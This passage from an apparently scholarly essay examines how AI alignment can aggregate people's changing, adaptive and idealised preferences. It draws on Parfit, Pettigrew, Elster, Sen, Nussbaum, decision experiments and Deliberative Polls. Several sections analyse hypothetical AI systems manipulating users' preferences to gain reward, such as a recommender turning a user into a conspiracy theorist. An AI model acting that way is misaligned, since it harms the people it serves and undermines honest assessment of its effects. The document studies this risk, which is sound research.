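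In Bob's case, it rules out any policy with even a small chance of influencing him, because each act of influence leaves ordinary Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would. Tired Diana's preferences rule out the nudge in the same way, which removes the reason for having an AI trainer.

The rule becomes stricter as the system becomes better at changing people, because every self the person could become has a veto, including selves only the system could produce. If a chatbot could turn someone into a fanatic who rejects all medical advice, the fanatic's veto could block advice that every other version of the person would welcome. It may be desirable to restrict the most persuasive systems most tightly, but it seems wrong to let a self nobody wants to create decide what help a person gets now.

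The rule also requires a clear definition of inaction. A recommender system has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They add that if no action satisfies the rule, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a product designed to hold people's attention, but it would also count against a tutor whose pupils dislike practice until they improve.

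### Earlier and later selves as voters

Choosing among these objectives means combining the conflicting preferences of one person at different times, much as a voting rule combines those of different people. Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may feel that he cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man. Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the wife.

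Parfit thought the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, which makes it natural to compare a distant self to another person. He also discussed a "present-aim" theory, on which people have reason to act on the aims they have now. Carroll and colleagues liken this theory to initial reward.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes combining the selves by giving each a weight and choosing the option with the highest weighted average. If ordinary Bob has weight w and the conspiracy theorist has weight 1 − w, each step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). With equal weights, inaction scores −45 and influence scores 0, so the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It should leave him alone only if ordinary Bob has more than about 65 per cent of the weight.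 The method makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set the weights.

Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant advance but raise two difficulties. First, if people reassess the weights at each decision, sensible weights can still produce inconsistent plans. Second, ordinary Bob's score of −100 may already include his opinion of becoming a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case it is unclear what the weights should add. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self, remained unconvinced by Pettigrew's solution.

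A weighted average also assumes that the scores of different selves are on a common scale, as does real-time reward. In a further example, one self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20, so both prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores both options higher. The winning policy is therefore one that both selves reject, whereas most voting rules would not choose an option that everyone agrees in rejecting.

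A person's different selves could also exaggerate their scores strategically. Over ten steps, ordinary Bob could prevent the influence by scoring the first act below −800, but the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

The most important difference from an election is that the AI's actions determine who judges it. In an ordinary vote, the voters exist before anyone counts their ballots. Under real-time reward, a system that leaves Bob alone for ten steps gets ten scores from ordinary Bob, while one that influences him throughout gets one score from ordinary Bob and nine from the conspiracy theorist he becomes.

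This also makes approval after the fact weak evidence. Whether the system persuades Taylor to become a cook or a teacher, Taylor approves afterwards. Either result would look like a success in a satisfaction survey, so the survey wouldn't show whether the system had chosen the better career.

Fixed weights would stop the system from gaining votes in this way, but the developer would have to assign weights to selves who may never exist. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew suggested asking whether people approve of the influence both before and after it. Bob's conversion fails that test because he objects beforehand. ParetoUD extends the test to every self the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that their model could describe a whole society, with θ standing for its members' combined preferences.

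### Setting limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence people and propose to govern how they do it. They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. This is a fair practical complaint, although ParetoUD does not always recommend inaction. Inaction always passes the first part of the test, but the efficiency condition can rule it out, as Taylor's case shows.

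They model a person's beliefs separately from the person's preferences, which they divide into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate what the AI system does from the design of the interaction, which people control and which includes how the system presents options. The system should try to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while respecting five constraints that each leave something for people to decide.

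| Constraint | What it requires | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | How to measure conflict and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back at the end | When the end comes and how much regret is acceptable |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to how they would have developed under a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
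| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in the factual errors that shape preferences | Which beliefs count and what counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping the person's options open when their preferences are unclear | Which options matter |

The epistemic integrity constraint is the most useful addition because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Showing Bob conspiracy theories violates the constraint if the theories are false, because it increases the errors behind his preferences. Nudging Diana to exercise with truthful information does not violate it. The constraint can't help with Taylor or Derek, whose choices need not involve any factual mistake, and Kanwal and Tran say that it should not apply to moral disagreement.

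Reflective endorsement gives much less protection because it relies on the judgment of the person's final self. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion, as he does under final reward, so the other constraints would have to prevent it.

Bounded influence could do so, but the proposed formula can miss some influence. It measures the distance between the average preference state expected under the AI system and the average under the baseline. If preferences are points on a scale, a system with an even chance of pushing someone to either extreme could leave the average unchanged, and the formula would then register no influence. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do, would detect the change.

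Kanwal and Tran intend a second limit to cap the speed of change, but it caps the distance from the baseline at each step. It would therefore allow a sudden jump to just inside the limit and reject a slow change that ended slightly outside it.

Kanwal and Tran presented the proposal at a workshop as a sketch and did not test it on a real system, so such faults may be easy to fix. Deciding who sets the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran assign the design of interactions to "designers and institutions" but don't say who would choose the baseline or decide how much influence is too much. They call these modelling decisions and acknowledge that each reflects normative commitments. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor instead of with minimal intervention. Where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, they think intervention may be needed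 to preserve a person's agency. Whoever makes these judgments could prohibit or require a change in people's preferences.

An AI company would have a conflict of interest in setting the limits, since a generous limit could let it make users more attached to its product. Users could set their own limits, but then Alice's problem returns, because the Alice who sets the limit disagrees with the Alice who wants it lifted. A vote on the limits after years of use would count the opinions of people whom the system had already changed. A vote before release would avoid that, but could lock in the preferences people had at the time.

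As a compromise, an outside body could set limits before the system is released and review them at fixed dates, comparing users' views on them with those of similar non-users. If the two groups disagreed, the reviewers would still have to decide whether the users had learned something or the system had merely won them over.

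## Preferences adapted to poor options

Like AI systems, poverty, illness or years of bad service can change what people want, long before anyone asks for their preferences. People with few options sometimes stop wanting the ones they lack, and a voting rule then counts their resignation as a free choice. Philosophers call these preferences adaptive.

### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who set out the idea in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, and expanded it in his book *Sour grapes* (1983). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If the aim of social choice is to satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing when someone else gets the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preference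 is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

Wanting many things that are out of reach is hard to live with. Elster thinks a psychological drive relieves this tension by making those things seem less attractive, without the person choosing the change. He distinguishes this adaptation from five similar processes.

| Process | Example | How adaptation differs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A farm worker moves to the city and finds that he likes it | Returning to the old situation tends to reverse it |
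| Precommitment | Two people marry so that neither can leave on a whim | The limits come first and the preference follows |
| Manipulation | Rulers set out to make their subjects want little | It comes from the person's own need to escape frustration |
| Character planning | A Stoic trains himself to want only what he can get | The person does not intend it |
| Wishful thinking | An employee who misses a promotion decides that the managers fear her ability | It changes how much she values the job, not what she believes about the managers |

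Adaptation and character planning can leave a person with the same preferences, but Elster says they usually work differently. Someone in a disappointing marriage might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the people who turned them down. Character planning might instead mean deliberately learning to appreciate the person who accepted. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get.

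Other writers use the idea more broadly. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure, and he doubts that such a person is doing well. Elster would count some of these cases as manipulation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats the fox's case as only one type of adaptation.

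The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Jayamma, one of the Indian women she has written about, carried bricks at a kiln for years and accepted that only men could move up to better-paid work. Elsewhere in India, women with too little food and no reliable clean water apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to expect more.

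### Adding up reported satisfaction

Suppose a developer can afford to improve its chatbot in only one of two languages, each with 50 users. The chatbot works well in the first language but makes frequent mistakes in the second, where users have come to expect little. The table shows invented satisfaction scores on a ten-point scale.

| | First language, before and after improvement | Second language, before and after improvement |
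|---|---|---|
| As users report it | 6 → 8 | 7 → 8 |
| If everyone had the first group's expectations | 6 → 8 | 3 → 7 |

Improving the first language adds a reported total of 100 points and improving the second adds 50, so a rule that maximises total satisfaction picks the first. If both groups had the same expectations, improving the second would add 200 points and improving the first 100, so the rule would pick the second.

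A rule that protects the least satisfied users also picks the first language. By the reported figures, the lowest score is 7 if the first language is improved and 6 if the second is. If users had equal expectations, those scores would be 3 and 6, and the rule would pick the second language.

No fairness requirement on the rule can prevent this. If another 100 users reported the same scores but had a chatbot that worked well in both languages, a rule that uses only the reports would have to make the same decision for both groups. Such a rule can treat all users alike, follow unanimous preferences and discourage strategic answers, and still give less to people who have learned to ask for less. Discouraging strategic answers doesn't help because the adapted users are sincere.

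Sen and Williams make a similar complaint in their introduction. They argue that utilitarianism uses only information about how much utility each person has, so people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

Voting by rankings avoids part of the problem. The second group still prefers better service to worse, so in a vote between the two improvements each group would choose its own language and the vote would tie. Sen explains the difference with a person whose ranking of goods stays the same while everything becomes less satisfying. Suppose this person gets bundle X in the first year and rates it 8, when the better bundle Y would have rated 10. In the second year the person gets Y, but now rates it only 6 and X only 4. The person ranks Y above X in both years, but reported satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 6.

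Using rankings does not avoid the problem when adaptation changes the ranking itself, as it did for the fox. If 55 of 100 people vote against a new service, and 15 of them do so only because they long ago gave up hope of using it, the service loses 55 to 45 when it would otherwise have won 60 to 40.

### When better options make people less satisfied

Elster's essay applies the idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people in pre-industrial Britain rate their lives at 7 and would rate industrial life at 5. After industrialisation they still rate industrial life at 5, but they would now rate the old life at 2. They also want a wider prosperity, which they would rate at 9. They are less satisfied than before, yet they don't want to go back.

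A method based on rankings gives no answer here, because people prefer the old life before the change and the new life after it. A method based on total satisfaction recommends against industrialising, because satisfaction would fall from 7 to 5. Elster rejects that recommendation because people who want more than their circumstances allow have gained some autonomy. He thinks this gain can sometimes outweigh the lost satisfaction, but he doesn't say how to weigh the two. He also concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could reasonably ignore.

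Elster found the same pattern in research on American soldiers in the Second World War, who were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where it was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions raised hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers in the other branches may have stopped wanting promotion because it was so unlikely. On either explanation, the system with fewer promotions would have scored higher in a satisfaction survey.

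### Patients who rate their condition higher than the public does

When health economists value treatments, they have to choose between ratings from patients and ratings from the general public. They can get these ratings by asking how many years of full health a person would accept in place of ten years with a condition. Someone who would accept 5.6 years gives the condition a value of 0.56, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In an often-cited 1978 study, David Sackett and George Torrance found that dialysis patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56, while members of the general public valued it at 0.39.

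The choice of ratings affects different treatments in opposite ways.

| Treatment | Value by patients' ratings | Value by the public's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gives someone ten more years of life on dialysis | 5.6 healthy years | 3.9 healthy years |
| Frees someone from dialysis for ten years | 4.4 healthy years | 6.1 healthy years |

If a health service discounts patients' ratings of their own condition as adaptation, it values a cure more highly but values keeping those patients alive less. Discounting contented answers therefore doesn't always help the people who gave them. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, normally uses the public's ratings, while its Swedish counterpart has preferred those of people who have the condition.

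The case for trusting patients is that they know what dialysis is like. Healthy people may focus too much on the hours on the machine and forget how much of life stays the same. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues tested this by prompting dialysis patients and healthy people to report their mood at random moments during a week. They found little difference in mood between the groups. Patients seem to get used to dialysis in a way that healthy people fail to predict.

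But those moods don't show that the patients had stopped wanting to be healthy. The patients in the 1978 study would still have given up nearly half their remaining years to be free of dialysis. Sen sees nothing puzzling in still valuing something after learning to be happy without it. The patients had adapted enough to be content without forming an adaptive preference. A satisfaction survey would miss their continued preference for health, which a choice between options would reveal.

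Patients who recover provide a further test of Elster's contrast between learning and adaptation. If they rated their condition highly because of what they had learned, they should keep doing so after they recover. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. By Elster's criterion, that looks more like adaptation than learning, though the researchers suggest that former patients may misremember what their lives were like.

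### Reported illness in India

People may also report less illness than they have. In the BMJ editorial *Health*, Sen (2002) contrasted people's own view of their health with what doctors observe, and warned that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. People in Kerala live relatively long lives but report far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives are shorter and health care is poor. Sen's explanation was that people with little education or medical care may come to see treatable illness as normal.

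In 2018, Kerala's rate of reported illness was 294 per 1,000 people, compared with 79 for India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) reports that Kerala has stayed well above the national average, and Bihar and Uttar Pradesh well below it. If the government divided health spending in proportion to reported illness, Kerala would get nearly four times the national average per person.

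Part of the gap is probably real, because Kerala has an older population. Part may also come from differences in diagnosis. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with medical tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so many of these people may have failed to report it because they didn't know they had it, rather than because they had lowered their standards for good health.

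Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, challenged Sen's explanation. If disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, they should report less of it, but in the national surveys the researchers analysed, people with no education reported more illness than the most educated. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes, however, that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger. The result therefore depends on whether researchers compare people by schooling or by wealth, and neither comparison shows how much any individual has adapted.

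### Tests for distrusting a preference

Elster concludes that nobody can identify an adaptive preference without knowing how the person acquired it, but he suggests some indirect clues. If someone wants their present way of life and knows they are free to leave it, they have not merely adapted to necessity. A person who wants many things they can't have has probably not adapted their preferences to their options in general.

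Elster adds a formal condition that losing some options may make a person indifferent between two others they used to rank, but should never reverse the ranking. His example of a reversal is a free person who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once imprisoned, would rather be a guard than either a prisoner or a free person. A weakness of this condition is that learning can also reverse a ranking. Elster counts it as a violation when a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer mechanised farming, but the worker may have learned something about machines.

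Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster never defines autonomy and so can't explain why adaptation is bad. The process being unconscious doesn't explain it, because hunger and tiredness also arise unconsciously. Colburn argues that a person can hold an adaptive preference only while unaware of what caused it. The fox can hardly go on thinking the grapes sour once he admits that he thinks so only because he can't reach them, whereas a Stoic knows why his preferences have changed.

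This suggests testing a preference by telling people how they came to hold it and asking whether they still do. The test leaves the decision with them, but it fails when their upbringing has also shaped the standards they use to judge. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. If we defer to her considered view of her own wants, we count the wish her upbringing gave her and ignore her reluctance.

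A philosopher who wants to avoid this can judge preferences against an independent standard of a good life. Nussbaum uses a list of central capabilities that every person should have. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), asks whether a preference leads to a flourishing life, and tries to do so without treating oppressed people as incapable of choosing for themselves. Jayamma may have known that she would lose her job if she protested, in which case her silence was a reasonable choice among bad options. The remedy would then be to give her better options without overruling her choice.

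Critics call such standards paternalistic because someone else decides what makes a person's life good. The charge is serious when outsiders apply the standards to poor women, whose opinions already receive little attention. A voting rule that discarded adaptive preferences would make this worse by taking votes away from the people with the fewest options.

Many adapted preferences also seem reasonable. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people sensibly give up ambitions they can't achieve and put their effort into something else. A person who stops wanting to be a professional athlete after learning that they lack the talent has not suffered a loss of judgment. Bruckner proposes that adaptive preferences should count unless the person would reject them on reflection. This presumption is sensible for careers but less convincing for someone who has learned from deprivation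 to approve of wanting very little. Bruckner acknowledges that philosophers have yet to settle how much reflection is enough.

### Filtering preferences before the count

Some utilitarians propose correcting preferences before adding them up. The economist John Harsanyi, in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's collection, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He would count only the true preferences. He argues that this respects people's own standards, since what is good for someone ultimately depends on what that person wants.

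Harsanyi's filter would correct the fox's preference if the fox is merely mistaken about the grapes. It might not change Jayamma's preferences, because she already knew that men could get better-paid work. Harsanyi also concedes that people often lack reliable information about each other's true preferences.

His second filter would exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Excluding sadistic preferences is easy to accept, but excluding resentful ones could silence people just as they begin to expect more. For example, users who notice that a chatbot works much better in another language may well resent it.

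Sen and Williams describe a less risky kind of exclusion. In their example, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His wish about his own reading arguably deserves more weight than his stronger wish about hers. A developer could likewise give less weight to raters' wishes that a chatbot refuse requests only other people would make. This rule would need exceptions for requests that endanger others.

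In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin considered filters on the inputs and outcomes of collective decisions. A bill of rights filters outcomes by blocking certain results however people vote. Outcome filters suit adaptive preferences well because nobody has to decide whose contentment is genuine. In the two-language example, the developer could require a minimum accuracy in each language before counting anyone's satisfaction. Measured error rates would also distinguish users with good service from those who have learned to live with bad service, which satisfaction reports alone could not do. The developer would still have to decide what accuracy is sufficient and ask speakers of both languages which mistakes matter to them.

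## Counting considered preferences instead of immediate answers

Harsanyi wanted to count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Other philosophers have based theories of what is good for a person on this idea. If they are right, a rater's immediate answer is only evidence of the preference that should count. A voting rule should then use people's considered preferences, meaning the ones they hold after getting information and reflecting. Raters who overlooked a false claim would notice it, and people who disparaged an option because they couldn't have it would stop once they had tried it.

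### What a better-informed self would want

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly while nobody uses prestige, praise or rewards to influence them. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) counts the desires people would have if they properly understood what they wanted.

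Also in 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want him to drink clear fluids.

A rater who knew everything about diabetes would have no use for a chatbot's explanation of it and might prefer a one-line answer. Railton's wording avoids this problem because it has the rater choose on behalf of the person they were before they learned any of it. The rater would then probably pick the full explanation.

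Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a goal for a future AI system far more capable than people. The system would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who knew this would give him box B. Yudkowsky expected harder cases, where the results of extrapolation could vary widely ("spread") or wishes would still conflict with each other ("muddle"). He wanted the system to be cautious when either was large.

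In voting terms, the proposal replaces each person's ballot with a predicted one and acts only on broad agreement. When nearly all the predicted ballots are the same, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The proposal offers much less guidance on questions where well-informed people would still disagree.

### Different routes to full information

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information is harder to imagine than these theories suggest. To judge whether a monk's life or a soldier's would be better for them, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. If they lived one life and then the other, the first would change how they experienced the second, and the reverse order might leave them with the opposite preference. Sobel considered having the person forget each life before starting the next and then remember all of them at once, but he saw no reason to trust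 the judgment of someone who had just been through that.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that only people who have certain traits or lack certain knowledge can appreciate some lives. A person who has known every kind of disappointment can no longer find out what it is like to be naive. An all-knowing judge might also have so little in common with the actual person that its advice would carry no weight with them.

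These objections are strongest against comparisons between whole lives. A rater comparing two chatbot responses needs to know much less, mainly whether the claims are true and how readers are likely to act on them. But the order in which raters learn things can matter here too. A rater who first reads about patients frightened by blunt advice may judge a response by its tone, while one who first reads about patients who ignored gentle advice may judge it by its clarity. They may still disagree after both have read all the material.

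The order in which a person learns information works like a frame, so Bernheim and Rangel's test applies. A person has a considered preference for A over B only if no reasonable order leads them to choose B. The 15 raters who missed a false claim in response B would probably pass, since learning about the claim should turn them against B whenever they learn of it. Taylor, who would be happy as either a cook or a teacher depending on the AI system's influence, would fail. Many people would therefore have only a partial ranking even with full information, and a vote on considered preferences could have several possible winners.

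### Whether the informed self has authority

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different problem for theories that define a person's good by what they would want under ideal conditions. People trust a clock more when it works properly because there is a correct time for it to match. But these theories make a person's good depend on their wants, so there is no independent fact that ideal conditions would help them detect. Enoch therefore asks why their actual wants should not decide the matter. Someone could answer that idealising gives more plausible results, but Enoch considers it ad hoc to adopt a theory's central condition for that reason.

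Sobel later replied that people want things for what those things are, so a preference based on accurate information is about the actual option instead of a mistaken picture of it. This reply works well for the 15 raters, who wanted an accurate response but picked an inaccurate one, because correcting their choice serves an aim they already had.

The reply gives less support to other improvements, such as making people more patient, more consistent or more like the people they wish they were, because these may change what a person aims at. A developer who trained a system on an improved self's preferences would be using what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, and would have to explain why that self's judgment should override the user's.

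### Repairing inconsistent choices

Nobody can observe a fully informed self. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) suggest observing how real people behave under better conditions, instead of stipulating it in a thought experiment. These conditions might make people's answers more stable or better informed, or only different. Whoever sets the conditions could also push people towards a particular answer.

One mild procedure is to show people that their choices conflict with a rule they accept and let them decide what to do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented 110 people, mostly students, with rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could have a rule determine a later choice or make it themselves, and their earnings could depend on the result. Averaged across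 six standard rules, about 85 per cent chose to follow the rule. Only about 10 per cent chose to follow deliberately perverse versions, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A.

Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. In the lottery choices that came next, people who had selected a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not selected it. The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

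| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, also pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence: keep the same preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
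| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Perverse versions | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that left a conflict.)

Transitivity matters most for voting, because a person whose choices run in a circle has no ranking to submit. But making the choices consistent doesn't settle which ranking the person has. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Reversing the first choice makes B their favourite, reversing the second makes it C, and reversing the third makes it A. If they keep any two of these choices, transitivity requires them to reverse the other, so a designer who decides which pair of options comes last may be suggesting which choice to reverse.

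Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed the finding in *Reconsidering mistakes*, which reanalysed the data and added a new experiment with 451 people on the irrelevant-alternatives rule. They conclude that people see their violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but find no evidence of this for the other four rules.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 31 per cent of conflicts. They changed them to fit the rule's perverse opposite just as often, so some may have been going along with whichever rule was on the screen. Participants who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop the independence rule as to change their choices, while those below average were twice as likely to change their choices.

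Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original procedure favoured the rules. They left out the perverse versions, which may have made the standard rules look good by comparison. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break a rule and displayed them so that people could see it. In the following pair, one random draw determines what both lotteries pay.

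| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 has a 38 per cent chance. The dominance rule therefore favours Lottery 1. Yet anyone who picks it has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2.

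The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules, which makes 948 combinations of person and rule. About a quarter of these were clear violations, and Herweg and colleagues class 70 per cent of them as intentional and 30 per cent as mistakes. The intentional share may be too high, because they count someone as breaking a rule on purpose if that person never selected it, broke it and then changed nothing. Some of these people may not have bothered to click the button needed to make a change.

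The two studies calculate their percentages from different bases, but their conclusions are nearly opposite. Both studies invited people to reconsider, and the result apparently depended on how the invitation was designed, much as first answers depend on how a question is framed. Each experiment took place in a single session, so neither shows whether the revised choices were more stable than the original ones.

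### Discussion and the shape of disagreement

People can also reconsider their preferences together. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions and receives balanced briefing material. They then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answer the same questions again. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) studied nine of these polls, covering 13 issues, to test whether discussion could reduce a well-known problem with majority voting.

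Suppose 99 people rank three ways to generate electricity.

| People | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, gas, wind |
| 33 | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, wind, coal |
| 33 | Wind, coal, gas | Wind, gas, coal |

Before discussion, coal beats gas, gas beats wind and wind beats coal, each by 66 votes to 33. This is a majority cycle, so whichever option wins, 66 people would prefer the same alternative. After discussion, gas beats both of the others by 66 to 33, which ends the cycle even though nobody has changed their favourite.

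The rankings after discussion are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. The line runs from coal (cheap and dirty) through gas to wind (clean and expensive). The third group's original ranking didn't fit because it put the middle option last. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

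List and colleagues used S to measure how close a group's preferences are to being single-peaked. S is the largest share of people whose rankings fit one arrangement of the options along a line. A ranking fits if the person likes options less the further they lie from the favorite in either direction. If nobody is indifferent between options, S is at least 2/3 with three options and at least 1/3 with four. In the example, S rises from 2/3 to 1.

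| How familiar the public was with the issue | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Little known, such as electricity policy in Texas | 7 | +0.141 |
| In between, such as the goals of electricity policy | 3 | +0.116 |
| Well known, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | −0.006 |

This is better evidence of learning than the lottery experiments provide. In the polls that tested factual knowledge, the share of correct answers rose by about 22 percentage points. S also rose more among participants who knew more at the end (0.147) than among those who knew less (0.052). Participants' first choices became slightly more divided on average, but they increasingly saw the options as lying on a common line. In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the airport before tax sharing and half afterwards, and the results suggest that most of the gain came from the discussions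 themselves.

A developer who held the vote after discussion rather than before it would often have got a different result. On eight of the 13 issues, discussion changed which option beat every other option in pairwise contests.

The choice of voting rule still matters when rankings are single-peaked. In the first example, the 100 raters' rankings were already single-peaked, because nobody put response B last, yet common voting rules produced three different winners.

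Some people may also have good reasons for a ranking that doesn't fit the line. Someone who ranks wind first, coal second and gas last may want clean energy but worry about jobs in a coal town. If discussion focuses on cost and pollution, that person may learn something about gas or may just stop mentioning the jobs, and S would rise in either case.

Participants in a Deliberative Poll can be influenced by the organisers, who write the briefing material and choose the experts, and by the other members of their small group. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes the aim of deliberation as moving people towards the attitudes they would have with unlimited information and reflection. It sets out three fears about small groups: that opinions become more alike, move towards the nearer extreme, or shift towards the views of socially advantaged members. The published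 version reports no strong or routine pattern of any of these across many Deliberative Polls. This may be partly because of trained moderators and balanced material, which ordinary online discussions lack.

### Reflection led by an AI model

A weekend of moderated discussion is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models to help people reflect. But Brandt's therapy ruled out influence from a therapist's prestige, and an AI model that seems knowledgeable may have that kind of influence even when it only asks questions.

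In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model question people about their views and then predict their judgments. In the first of two studies, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent that collected apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards three other agents with their own orchards.

Each person commented on a few examples. The model then predicted which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the person could revise their definition of respect. Next, the system generated a question about the case with the most uncertain prediction. Uncertainty was 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the model gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an uncertainty of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.2. The model then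 used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new cases.

Participants then labelled 50 cases. The model predicted their labels with 68 per cent accuracy (on a measure that corrects for one label being more common), compared with 59 per cent for a version that received people's comments on examples without reflective dialogue. In the second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. That result is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 27 points. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels did better, at 79 per cent.

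The dialogue helped the model predict people's labels, but the studies don't show that it gave people better or more stable preferences, because participants labelled the cases only after the dialogue. Suppose the model suggests a feature that a person has never considered, and the person adopts it. The model then predicts the person's labels from a conversation that includes its own suggestion, so its predictions are accurate partly because it influenced the labels.

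Blair and colleagues report that the suggestions led several participants to revise their definition of respect, and they count this in favour of the system. They may be right, since a good question can reveal something a person cares about. To distinguish this from steering, researchers would need labels collected before the dialogue and again some weeks later, and a second version of the system that made different suggestions.

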